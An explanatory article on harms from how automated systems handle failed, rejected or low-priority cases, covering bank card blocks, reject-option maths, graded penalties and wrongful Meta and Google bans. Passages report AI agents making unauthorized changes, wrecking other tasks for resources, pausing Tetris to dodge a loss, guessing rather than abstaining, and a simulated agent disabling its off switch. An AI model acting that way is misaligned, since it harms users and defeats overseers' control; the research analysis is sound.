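# Harms from how automated systems treat failed, rejected and low-priority cases

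## What the failure branch of an objective is

An automated system's *failure branch* is what it does with cases it classifies as failed, rejected or low-priority, including its own failures. For example, a bank's fraud filter stops a payment, moderation software removes a post, a driverless car that loses track of the road pulls over, and triage software leaves a patient with a mild complaint waiting. The *main branch* is what the system does with cases that pass. A system's objective is the goal or numerical score that designers build and tune it to meet. They usually write the objective with the main branch or the sorting itself in mind, and the metrics reflect it. The failure branch can therefore do a good deal of harm while the system scores well.

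### One blocked card

Card-fraud filters are a convenient example because Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service publishes its decisions on complaints against banks. *DRN-5799890* concerns Mrs C, a Barclays customer who was abroad in June 2025. Barclays' software flagged a payment as possibly fraudulent and texted her to ask whether it was genuine. Her phone plan did not let her send texts from abroad, so she did not reply, and Barclays blocked the card. About a day after the text, she was unable to pay at a restaurant. The bank's chat function told her to phone. By her account, she borrowed a stranger's phone, the agent hung up on her, and she had to leave her passport and belongings at the restaurant while she went back to her hotel for another way to pay. Barclays accepted that it could have handled the call better and paid her £150, but the ombudsman found nothing wrong with the block.

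The *trigger* is the condition that sends a case into the failure branch, here a suspicious-looking payment followed by an unanswered text. The *treatment* is the action the system then takes on the case, here the block and Barclays' insistence that Mrs C phone its fraud department. Much of what followed consisted of *side effects*, which are consequences of a system's action that its objective neither specifies nor measures. A fraud filter's score may well count frauds caught and genuine payments stopped, but it doesn't count a passport left at a restaurant.

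Customers often cannot find out what triggered a block. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5752332*, a man whose Tesco Bank card stopped working late at night at an airport asked to see the evidence, and the ombudsman declined because fraud criteria are business sensitive. Payments can also keep failing after a bank says it has lifted a block. In the Service's *DRN 5794751*, Halifax told a customer that it had lifted a block on 7 March 2025, but his payments failed again the next day and he had to contact the fraud team on 10 March.

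A *fallback* is the treatment a machine or software agent applies when it judges that it cannot continue its own task normally. The driverless car pulling over is a fallback, and so is a chatbot handing a question to a person.

### Unacceptable, unmanageable, last in line

Cases reach the failure branch for different reasons. The system may reject a case, for example because a payment looks like fraud or a post breaks a rule. It may be unable to handle the case. Or it may accept the case but put it last, so any harm comes from the wait.

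Research on the *reject option* deals with cases that a model cannot handle, by letting it return "no answer" in place of a prediction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two grounds for doing this. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the right answer for inputs of that sort, for instance because the information it has does not separate two classes, and more training data may not help. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike anything in the training data, as when a sensor breaks. "Reject" in this literature means that the model abstains, so a loan application rejected in this sense has not yet been turned down and may go to a loan officer.

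In practice a single case can pass through all of these conditions. Barclays' software flagged Mrs C's payment as uncertain and asked her about it, and when she didn't reply, the case was handled as fraud. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5883420* describes a similar case, in which the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) blocked Miss O's card on 30 August 2025 while she was overseas. She asked by webchat for someone to call her, but nobody did, so what began as a suspicious payment had in effect become a low-priority callback. She got the block removed only on 5 September, once she was home.

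### Wrong case or wrong treatment

Harm occurs in the failure branch when the system sends a case there by mistake, or when it sends a case there correctly but then treats it badly.

A *false positive* is a legitimate or harmless case that sets off the trigger. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes a British example. The testing company ETS ran voice recognition software on recordings of an English test that immigrants took to qualify for visas, to catch people sitting the test for someone else. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. ETS declared a test invalid only if two staff members agreed, which they did for more than half of the flagged tests. The government cancelled visas and began deportations based on the results. Some of those candidates may have cheated, but software that flags nearly every recording does little to distinguish cheats from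 honest candidates.

A system can be right that a task has failed and still respond badly. Suppose an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, has to install a package and finds the disk full. It correctly concludes that it cannot go on, but then empties the Downloads folder and destroys a large file that another agent has just finished fetching. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce its tests of agents that compete for resources. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi also had good reason to end its trip, but it dragged an injured pedestrian while pulling over.

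One case can involve both sources. The ombudsman found RBS's block on Miss O's card fair, because banks have to look out for suspicious payments, but found its failure to call her back unreasonable. The £200 award was for that failure. Miss O said she had borrowed from friends and strangers to get by and still owed more than £1,000, but the ombudsman did not hold RBS responsible for this debt. A block can be fair given what the bank knew and still be a false positive, as this one appears to have been.

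The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A more accurate filter would put fewer people in Miss O's position but would not help those still in it. A prompt phone call would have helped her even with the same filter. Better treatment reduces the harm from a flag, whether the flag is mistaken or correct.

Hoffmann makes a related distinction between *AI failures*, in which a system errs or malfunctions, and *integration harm*, in which a system works as intended but hurts people because of where it is used. In a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends on press reports, 89 involved AI failures. Hoffmann warns that the press probably underreports integration harm because it is less spectacular. The press likely underreports bad treatment of correctly sorted cases too, since a wrongful arrest makes the news more easily than a correctly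 flagged customer's six-week wait for an answer.

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

The share of people in the failure branch who are there by mistake depends heavily on how rare the real targets are. Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to offenders. Its software detects 90% of the offenders and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent accounts. It then flags 900 offenders and 9,999 innocent accounts, so about 92% of the 10,899 flagged accounts are innocent.

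In general, if *p* is the share of offenders among all accounts, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then the innocent share of the flagged accounts is

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*].

When *p* is very small, *f* has to be very small too. For even half of the flags in this example to be correct, the platform would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, one eleventh of its current rate.

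At a similar error rate, a much smaller share of flags is wrong when offenders are more common. The fraud model in *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) wrongly flagged 190 of 114,044 legitimate transactions, a false positive rate of 0.167%, and correctly flagged 1,141 of 4,064 fraudulent ones. Only 14% of its flags were wrong, because about 3.4% of the transactions were fraudulent. If it flagged legitimate and fraudulent cases at the same rates among the 10 million accounts above, about 98% of its flags would be wrong. Fraud can be far rarer than 3.4%. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put it at around 0.002% of the value of payments in the European Economic Area in 2024 (EBA, 2025). That figure is a share of value, not of transactions, so it gives a sense of scale but cannot be used directly in the formula.

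Whether it is tolerable for 14% of flags to be wrong depends on what a flag does to the customer. The same fraud study scores its model on the assumption that wrongly declining a payment costs thirteen times as much as missing a fraud, because the bank loses business from the customer over the following years. The model's errors then cost 5,393 units (2,923 missed frauds plus 13 × 190 wrong flags). Flagging nothing would cost 4,064, so the bank would do better with no filter. This filter is worth using only if a wrong flag costs less than about six missed frauds. A bank could make filtering worthwhile with a better model, or with a gentler response to flags, such as a question the customer can answer from abroad.

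The base rate also depends partly on the choice of whom to scan. The Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, on proposals to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material, points out that scanning everyone without prior suspicion yields many false positives because it lowers the base rate. Better models, higher thresholds and more reviewers can reduce the problem.

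### Negative side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is a standard source in AI safety for the idea that an objective can do damage through what it leaves out. It lists "avoiding negative side effects" as one of five research problems. In its example, a robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If knocking over the vase is the quickest way and the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything worth protecting. An objective that names one aspect of the world in effect gives no weight to the rest, so even a tiny gain on that aspect can outweigh a large loss elsewhere. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, since the existing state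 of things may already reflect what people want.

In the vase example, the robot breaks the vase but still completes its task. A failure branch begins once the task has failed, and there the objective may offer even less guidance. If it penalizes failure, the penalty may be the same however the failure happens.

Two of their remarks concern fallbacks. One way to limit a robot's side effects is to compare what it does with what would happen if it did nothing, but suddenly stopping while carrying a heavy box is not passive. They also asked what a system should do after detecting a situation unlike its training. The natural answer is to ask a person, but sometimes there is no time, and they called the problem mostly unexplored for agents that learn from reward.

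*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) later defined negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, and noted that they can occur even when the objective is legitimate and matches what the user wants. One of its examples is a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house.

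Researchers can now count side effects in working agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change they made with the changes the user had authorized. Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% also made an unauthorized change. Ambiguous requests inflate that figure because the scoring treats their goal as met by default. On unambiguous tasks, it was 4.1%. Some requests were ambiguous because they fit more than one item. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward Alice's email when Alice has sent two with the same subject. The instructions gave the models an explicit fallback for such cases, which was to ask the user, but in 38.8% of these runs they acted without asking.

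Xie and colleagues found higher rates in a harsher setting. In each of their 268 cases, a new task needs a resource held by a task that is already running. In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished the new task and made the other one fail. This indicates what agents tend to do when they can't finish a task in the straightforward way. It doesn't show how often they wreck other work on an ordinary computer, because every case was designed to contain a conflict.

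### A subject without a name

Research on failure branches is spread over several fields and has no common name. Work on the reject option covers when a model should abstain, and work on *learning to defer* covers when it should pass a case to someone else, usually a human expert. Queueing theory deals with waiting, and safety engineering with bringing machines to a safe stop. Auditors and ombudsmen examine what institutions did to particular people. Doku (2026) notes in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that even neighbouring strands of machine learning differ in what happens after abstention, with a human expert taking over in one and the system reverting to a default ranking in another.

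The measures in use reflect this division of labour. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) proposed three for classifiers that can reject cases: accuracy on the cases kept, the share of keep-or-reject decisions that are correct, and how strongly errors concentrate among the rejected cases. All three are calculated from the numbers of correctly and incorrectly classified cases that were kept or rejected. They don't measure what happens after rejection, so a rejected medical scan counts the same whether a radiologist reads it within the hour or nobody ever reads it.

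*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes deferral rates because they don't show what happens to the deferred cases. Its method scores the agent and its human reviewers as one system. On a set of 750 clinical audits, the language models GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but they needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases respectively to reach the same 76% reliability target. The method depends on knowing how good the review is. If nobody carries out the review during the evaluation, its success rate, delay and cost must be assumed.

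## How a flat penalty makes a system indifferent to how it fails

The simplest way to account for failed or rejected cases is to give them all the same penalty, however the failure happens and however much it harms other people. This *flat penalty* gives a system an incentive to succeed, but it does nothing to favour careful treatment of a failed or rejected case over harmful treatment.

### Chow's rule

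In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for when a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, should decline to classify one. Suppose a correct classification costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and a rejection always costs *d*. If the most likely class has probability *p*, choosing it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, the chance that it is wrong. Rejecting the case costs *d*. The classifier therefore does better by rejecting whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *d*, or

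*p* < 1 − *d*.

With two classes, the likelier one always has a probability *p* of at least one half, so rejecting never lowers the expected loss if the rejection penalty *d* is one half or more. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if *d* is 0.2, knowing that *p* is above 0.8 is enough to decide against rejecting, whether *p* is 0.88 or 0.96.

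Suppose a bank applies the rule to payments with *d* = 0.1 and sets the cost of a missed fraud at 1. Its software gives a payment an 88% chance of being legitimate. Letting the payment through has an expected cost of 0.12 and blocking it costs 0.1, so the bank blocks it, whether the customer is buying a coffee or paying rent. But suppose blocking the coffee actually costs 0.02, because the customer can use another card, while blocking the rent costs 3, because the customer runs up late fees and may lose the flat. The bank should then still block the coffee but let the rent through. A bank would normally lose more from a missed fraud on the rent than on the coffee, but even if that loss were 20, the expected cost of letting the rent through would be 2.4, still less than 3.

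Chow's rule also applies the penalty *d* to correct rejections, which makes little sense for payments, since blocking a fraud helps the customer. If a block carries a penalty *c* only when the payment is legitimate, the bank should block when 1 − *p* is greater than *pc*, which means when *p* is below 1/(1 + *c*). The threshold is then about 98% for the coffee and 25% for the rent. At 88%, the bank still blocks the coffee and allows the rent.

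Research on the reject option often excludes cases where rejecting something is worse than misclassifying it. Condessa and colleagues assumed that such cases don't occur, since a system would then have no reason to reject anything. That assumption is reasonable if a rejected scan goes to a radiologist, but not if rejecting a payment means that someone's rent doesn't arrive.

The mathematics allows *d* to vary from case to case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the rejection cost as *c*(*x*), which can differ for every case *x*, and *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) uses a separate threshold for each bank transfer. But the costs that researchers allow to vary tend to be the bank's. In the card-fraud example in *Ensemble of Example-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Decision Trees* (2015), a missed fraud costs the amount of the transaction,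 while a false alarm costs only a fixed administrative expense to investigate.

Amazon's fraud system goes a step further, since it does put a price on bothering an honest customer. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe how it decides whether to pass an order or send it to a human investigator. The calculation includes a "friction" cost *f*, which is the business Amazon loses from a customer it wrongly investigates, or the price of a coupon to make up for it. If *v* is the order's price, *m* the profit margin, *l* the share of the price lost to a missed fraud and *c* the cost of an investigation, Amazon should pass the order when the probability of fraud is below

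1 − (*vl* − *c*) / (*v*(*m* + *l*) + *f*).

Suppose a $500 order has a 10% margin, a 90% loss share and a $5 investigation cost. If the friction cost, *f*, is $20, Amazon should investigate whenever the probability of fraud is above 14%. If *f* is $500, the threshold rises to about 56%. Despite this large effect, the formula uses a single value for *f*, so a delayed birthday card and a delayed wheelchair part count the same, and both count only as losses to Amazon.

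### A robot with a tray

The same gap appears in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. A robot might earn 10 for delivering a tray of hot soup and −1 for any failure. If a wheel jams on the way, the robot can no longer deliver the tray. Lowering it gently to the floor uses energy, which carries a further penalty of 0.2, so the robot ends up with −1.2. It gets −1 if it drops the tray, so training favours dropping it. If lowering the tray used no energy, the two would tie, and the reward would have no influence on which one the robot learned.

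A larger penalty doesn't help. If every failure scores −100, the robot gets −100.2 for being gentle and −100 for dropping the tray.

Flat penalties also encourage desperate attempts. Suppose the robot could lunge for the table, with a probability *q* of delivering the soup and a probability 1 − *q* of spilling it on the guests. The lunge is worth 10*q* − (1 − *q*), or 11*q* − 1, which beats giving up for any *q* above zero. If the designer instead sets the penalty at −1 for a tray on the floor and −5 for spilled soup, setting the tray down is worth −1.2, dropping it −5 and lunging 15*q* − 5. The robot should set the tray down unless the lunge has more than about a 25% chance of working.

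Economists call this *marginal deterrence*. George Stigler argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that if a thief loses a hand for stealing five dollars, the thief may as well steal five thousand. Penalties have to rise with the harm so that people who are going to break the law anyway still have a reason to choose the lesser offence. This reasoning arguably applies better to machines than to thieves. Thieves often don't know the exact penalties, and most have some scruples that don't come from the law, while a robot trained only on the reward above has no other restraint.

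### Avoiding the penalty

A system can sometimes avoid a penalty without doing the task. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy VII wrote software that played Nintendo games by trying to increase numbers in the console's memory that had gone up when a person played well. At Tetris it stacked the pieces badly. Just before it would have lost, it paused the game indefinitely, which avoided the drop in score that losing would have caused. A complaints department that counts only wrong decisions could likewise do well by never deciding the hard cases.

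Language models have usually faced the opposite incentive, because tests give them no credit for declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare them to students guessing in an exam. The researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. If the model's best answer has a probability *q* of being right, answering scores *q* on average and abstaining scores 0, so answering is better whenever *q* is above zero. Even a date picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores higher on average than saying "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit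 for "I don't know".

Their remedy is to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence level stated in the question. Answering is then worth

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *q* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (their paper prints 2, apparently a slip) and 9 points at 0.9. Some exams for people, including older versions of the American SAT, have used similar deductions.

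*Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this is Chow's rule in different units. Compared with a perfect score of 1, "I don't know" loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + *t*/(1 − *t*), which equals 1/(1 − *t*). If we rescale so that a wrong answer loses 1 point, abstaining loses 1 − *t*, so *d* = 1 − *t*. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has *t* = 0 and therefore *d* = 1, so it penalizes admitting ignorance as much as making a mistake.

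Jiang also proves that the benefit of abstaining depends on what a model has to learn. For questions with two possible answers, abstaining brings no benefit up to *t* = 0.5. Above that, it can offset much of the higher penalty for errors if the model is learning a single cut-off on a scale. If the model is learning an interval with two ends, abstaining can offset only a little of that penalty when data is plentiful. A good scoring rule can't give a model the ability to identify which of its answers are doubtful.

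The new penalty separates wrong answers from abstentions, but it is still flat across wrong answers, so a wrong birthday gets the same penalty as a wrong drug dose. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty might reflect real-world harm, but they consider that impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

### How often leading models guess

Leading models differ greatly in how often they answer wrongly when they could have abstained. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge whose current version dates from October 2026, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort, have the lowest rate, at 4%. The small model LFM3-1.7B is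 next at 8%, so a low rate doesn't require broad factual knowledge.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best overall result at maximum effort, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it answered about 12% of questions wrongly, which is roughly 57% of the questions it did not get right. The 57% figure only approximates how often the model guessed, because it includes errors the model had good reason to believe and leaves out lucky guesses.

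The net score takes off one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5. A harsher penalty could reverse the ranking. Suppose a more cautious model gets 60% of questions right and 1.6% wrong, a hallucination rate of 4%. Its net score would be about 58, well below Fable's. If each wrong answer took off 9 points instead, the cautious model would score about 46 and Fable −29, assuming neither changed its answers. Which model is better therefore depends on how much an error harms the person asking.

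These differences also show a limit of the exam analogy. Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but it evidently doesn't force developers to build models that guess, since they all face much the same benchmarks and some of their models rarely do.

### Stating a penalty is not enough

A model could in principle adjust to whatever penalty the user announces. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models, mostly from 2025, with stated penalties of up to 100 points. At 100 points, answering is better than abstaining only above 99% confidence, but the models almost never abstained. Their reported confidence still contained some useful information. Applying the best cut-off to the confidence GPT-5-mini reported improved its average score on a set of very hard questions from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

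Training a model to respond to a graded penalty can fail because the training method itself can flatten the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt failed. In group relative policy optimization, a common method, the model answers each question several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The division removes the effect of the penalty's size whenever a group contains only two different rewards.

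For example, suppose a model answers "I don't know" six times and wrongly twice in a group of eight answers. Each wrong answer scores 0.75 below the group's average with a penalty of 1, and 6.75 below it with a penalty of 9. The algorithm divides this gap by the standard deviation, which is also nine times larger with the higher penalty, so wrong answers get the same training signal, −1.73, in both cases. He and colleagues found that most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the algorithm was mostly learning from a flat penalty even though the designers had specified a graded one.

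He et al. left out the division. As they raised the requested accuracy from 10% to 90%, a small model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model did respond to the stated target, although its accuracy was still short of 90%.

### Penalties that create new side effects

A designer can try to penalize side effects in general instead of grading each kind of failure. An *impact penalty* lowers a robot's reward according to how much the robot changes the world compared with some baseline, and the hard part is choosing that baseline.

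Researchers often illustrate this with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase will fall off the end and break unless a robot rescues it. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for the rescue and loses 2 if the world ends up different from how it would have been had the robot never acted. If the robot rescues the vase and leaves it alone, it gets 8. If it rescues the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt to break, it gets 10, because the vase would have broken without the robot too. Undoing the rescue in this way is known as *offsetting*, and here a penalty meant to prevent damage encourages it.

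Using the initial state of the world as the baseline removes this incentive, since the vase was whole at the start. However, the robot then loses points for changes it did not cause, such as a person moving a chair, so it can gain by preventing people from making them.

A better fix compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The rescue still carries a penalty of 2, because the vase would otherwise break. But once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so putting it back adds another penalty of 2. The robot gets 8 if it leaves the rescued vase alone and 6 if it destroys the vase by putting it back.

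One method that uses this comparison, *attainable utility preservation*, measures impact by how much an action changes the robot's ability to pursue other goals. In a simple form, its reward for an action *a* is

*R*(*a*) − *λ* |*V*(*a*) − *V*(nothing)|,

where *R* is the ordinary reward, *V* is how well the robot could do on another goal afterwards and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The goal behind *V* can even be random, because an action that wrecks the surroundings tends to affect many goals at once. The vertical bars matter. In one simulated test, an agent faces imminent shutdown unless it disables its off switch. With a penalty only for lost abilities, it disables the switch, since staying on gives it more ability. The designers had to penalize gains as well, and to compare the results of waiting several steps, because an agent that waits only one step can still disable the switch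 afterwards.

Comparing step by step also has drawbacks. If the robot with the tray has already spilled the soup, doing nothing leaves the soup on the floor, so mopping counts as a further change. The penalty that stops the robot from undoing a rescue also discourages it from undoing a mistake. For a car on a bend, "doing nothing" means leaving the road, so every turn of the steering wheel counts as a large impact. The designer can choose a safer default for the comparison, such as braking to a stop, but must then know which default is safe.

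### Objections to graded penalties

A rough ordering of failures is often enough to set graded penalties, although critics can reasonably say that nobody knows the right numbers. In the tray example, the robot sets the tray down if the penalty for dropping it exceeds the penalty for a gentle failure by more than 0.2. In the payment example under Chow's rule, the bank only needs to know that the penalty for blocking the rent is more than 0.12, not that it is 3. A flat penalty also relies on an estimate, that all failures are equally bad, which designers usually know is wrong.

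The case for uniform penalties is stronger for public benchmarks than for deployed systems. Kalai and colleagues argue that stated thresholds, even if somewhat arbitrary, allow objective grading, whereas developers would struggle to agree on how harmful each error is. A bank doesn't need that agreement, because it knows its own customers and can see whether a payment is going to a café or a landlord.

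A second worry is that a learning system will exploit a more complicated score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) raises this worry about a method that rewards models for correct answers and for accurate statements of confidence. A model might deliberately give an answer it is sure is wrong, state a confidence of zero, and so score perfectly on confidence. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The trick then scores 0, while an honest answer with a probability *q* of being right scores more, averaging *q* − *q*(1 − *q*), or *q*². But if the designer doubles the weight on confidence, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right averages −0.12, which is worse than the trick. Graded scores can be exploitable, but a designer can find some of the loopholes by calculating the rewards beforehand.

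Rewarding safe failures too generously makes a system give up too often. If the robot earned +2 instead of −1 for setting the tray down, it should give up whenever its chance of delivering the soup fell below about 45%, rather than 25%. Similarly, a model that gets too much credit for abstaining will turn down questions it could have answered.

Very large penalties also cause trouble in training. The penalty *t*/(1 − *t*) is 9 at a confidence target of 90% and 99 at a target of 99%, so a few errors at high targets can outweigh everything else the model learns. He and colleagues dealt with this by shrinking all the rewards at high targets, more strongly as training went on. This doesn't change the break-even confidence, because the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one shrink by the same factor.

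Outsiders can exploit graded penalties too. If a bank is slower to block rent payments, fraudsters will label their transfers as rent. Butler and colleagues expect fraudulent orders to cluster just below whatever threshold Amazon sets, and their system gives extra weight to orders near that threshold when it updates. This is a good reason not to base the penalty for blocking a payment on anything a fraudster can type in. Two years of monthly payments to the same landlord are much harder to fake.

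## Removing content and closing accounts

Social media companies, email providers and AI chat services use software to look for posts, images and messages that break their rules. Once the software flags something, the company can delete it, suspend the user's account and others linked to it, and report the user to the authorities. The user may be able to appeal. Some platforms show a post to fewer people instead of removing it, which is more like giving it low priority than rejecting it.

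The software's score, such as the probability that an image shows child abuse, doesn't cover what the user will lose along with the account, how the police will respond or whether anyone will read the appeal.

### A father's medical photos

In February 2021 a nurse asked a couple in San Francisco to send photos of their toddler's swollen genitals before a video consultation. The father took them on his phone, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics. Kashmir Hill (2022) reported what happened next in the New York Times article *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor*, which calls the father Mark.

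Mark's phone automatically copied the photos to Google's servers, where software flagged them. Companies find many known abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints with a database, but these photos were new, so the software had to rely on a classifier trained to recognize unfamiliar abuse images. Two days after Mark took the photos, Google disabled his account. He lost his email, his contacts and the pictures of his son's first years. Because he also used Google's mobile phone service, he lost his phone number, and without it he couldn't receive the security codes he needed to get into other accounts.

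American companies must report apparent child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. San Francisco police obtained Mark's searches, location history, messages and photos from Google under a warrant. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but couldn't reach Mark because his phone number and email no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December 2021. He sent Google the police report, but Google still refused to restore his account.

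The original mistake is understandable, since a photo of a child's genitals doesn't show why someone took it. The later steps caused most of the harm, and they made each other worse, because closing the account delayed the news that the police had cleared Mark. The law required Google to report what looked like abuse material, but not to cut off his phone. The national center also counted the false alarm as a success, because it included his son among the more than 4,260 potential new victims it reported to the authorities that year.

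### Wrongful bans on Instagram and Facebook

In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, had banned them by mistake, often for alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, and its article *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes what some of them lost. Duncan Edmonstone, who has advanced lung cancer, spent 12 days cut off from private support groups where patients exchange advice about treatment. Yassmine Boussihmed lost clients when Meta banned the account she had spent five years building for her dress shop in Eindhoven. Talon Doak, a DJ in Calgary, told CTV News that Meta had said his appeal would take one to two days. About 130 days later he was still waiting, and he had gone through his busiest season without the account he used to find work.

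The accusation itself can do harm. Doak's notice cited child sexual exploitation, and so did the one Meta sent to Jesse Vetterl, a paramedic who worried about his reputation. A 21-year-old in Texas, whom the BBC calls Lucia, hopes to work in juvenile justice. Meta never told her which post had broken the rules, so she could only guess that a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops had triggered the ban.

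A human reviewer can apparently uphold a mistaken ban, and the system can repeat the mistake after the account is restored. In May 2025, Meta banned a former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, under its child exploitation policy, and he spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and wrote, "We're sorry we've got this wrong." Hours after the BBC asked Meta about the case, Meta banned him again, this time on Facebook too. He feared that the police would come to his door.

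Meta admitted in June 2025 that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups, but denied that there was a wider problem. It often reversed individual bans when the BBC raised them. Lucia, one banned user, had been locked out for just over two weeks. She got her account back about seven hours after the BBC contacted Meta's press office. Most of the evidence comes from the users themselves, and some who say they did nothing wrong surely broke the rules. But if a journalist's email can get a ban reversed within hours, whoever or whatever reviewed the ordinary appeal probably didn't examine the case carefully.

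Meta's published totals don't show how common such mistakes are, because they count wrongful removals as well as correct ones. Wrongful removals can be numerous when offenders are rare. In the first half of 2026, Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child exploitation content worldwide and detected more than 97% of them proactively, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). If one in a thousand of those actions were wrong, Meta would have made about 33,000 mistakes.

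### Fewer mistakes, longer waits

The complaints continued in 2026. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers. In March Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. It rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

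Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. A spokesman said Meta's older tools had banned all five users in the New York Times investigation that Constantin's article draws on. Meta (2026), in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta’s Apps With AI*, reported a larger gain in early tests on adult sexual solicitation, where AI systems found twice as many violations as review teams did and had a mistake rate more than 60% lower.

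These may be real improvements, and fewer wrongful bans would be a large benefit. But the figures cover only the sorting, and a user's loss also depends on *restoration time*, which is how long it takes to correct a mistake. If wrongful bans fell by 13% but the average one lasted twice as long because fewer people handled appeals, users would spend 0.87 × 2 = 1.74 times as many days locked out. That is a 74% increase, even though the published error rate would improve. It is unknown whether anything like this has happened at Meta, because the 13% figure doesn't include how long mistakes last.

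### From one account to several

Offenders often keep more than one account, so platforms have reason to look for the others. Meta's *Expanding Teen Account Protections and Child Safety Features* (2025) reports that specialist teams removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts for leaving sexualized comments or asking for sexual images on accounts featuring young children. Meta also removed 500,000 accounts linked to these, or nearly four for each one.

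That ratio would apply to mistaken removals too. If 1% of the original removals were wrong, those 1,350 mistakes would lead to the removal of another 5,000 accounts. The 1% is only an illustration, and the error rate of specialist teams may be much lower. But linked accounts don't always belong to the same person. *Family regains Facebook, Instagram accounts after mistaken suspension* (Pradelli and Mettendorf, 2025) reports that Meta mistakenly suspended Paige Hartman in Pennsylvania during a crackdown on child exploitation. Meta also locked out her daughter, whose account was linked to Hartman's because Hartman had set up parental controls.

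Meta shared information about the accounts it removed with other technology companies through Lantern, an industry programme on child safety. This helps catch people who move between platforms, but it also means that a wrong accusation on one platform can harm someone on others.

In July 2025, Meta also changed its rules so that it may disable an account for liking or saving child abuse content, where it had previously mentioned only restricting some features (Schneider, 2025, *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*). Someone who takes over an account can also get its owner banned. Constantin reports that after hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organization in New York, Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material.

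### Little between a warning and a ban

In June 2026, Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its moderation decisions, examined a permanent account ban for the first time. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board agreed with the ban but criticized how Meta punishes accounts in general.

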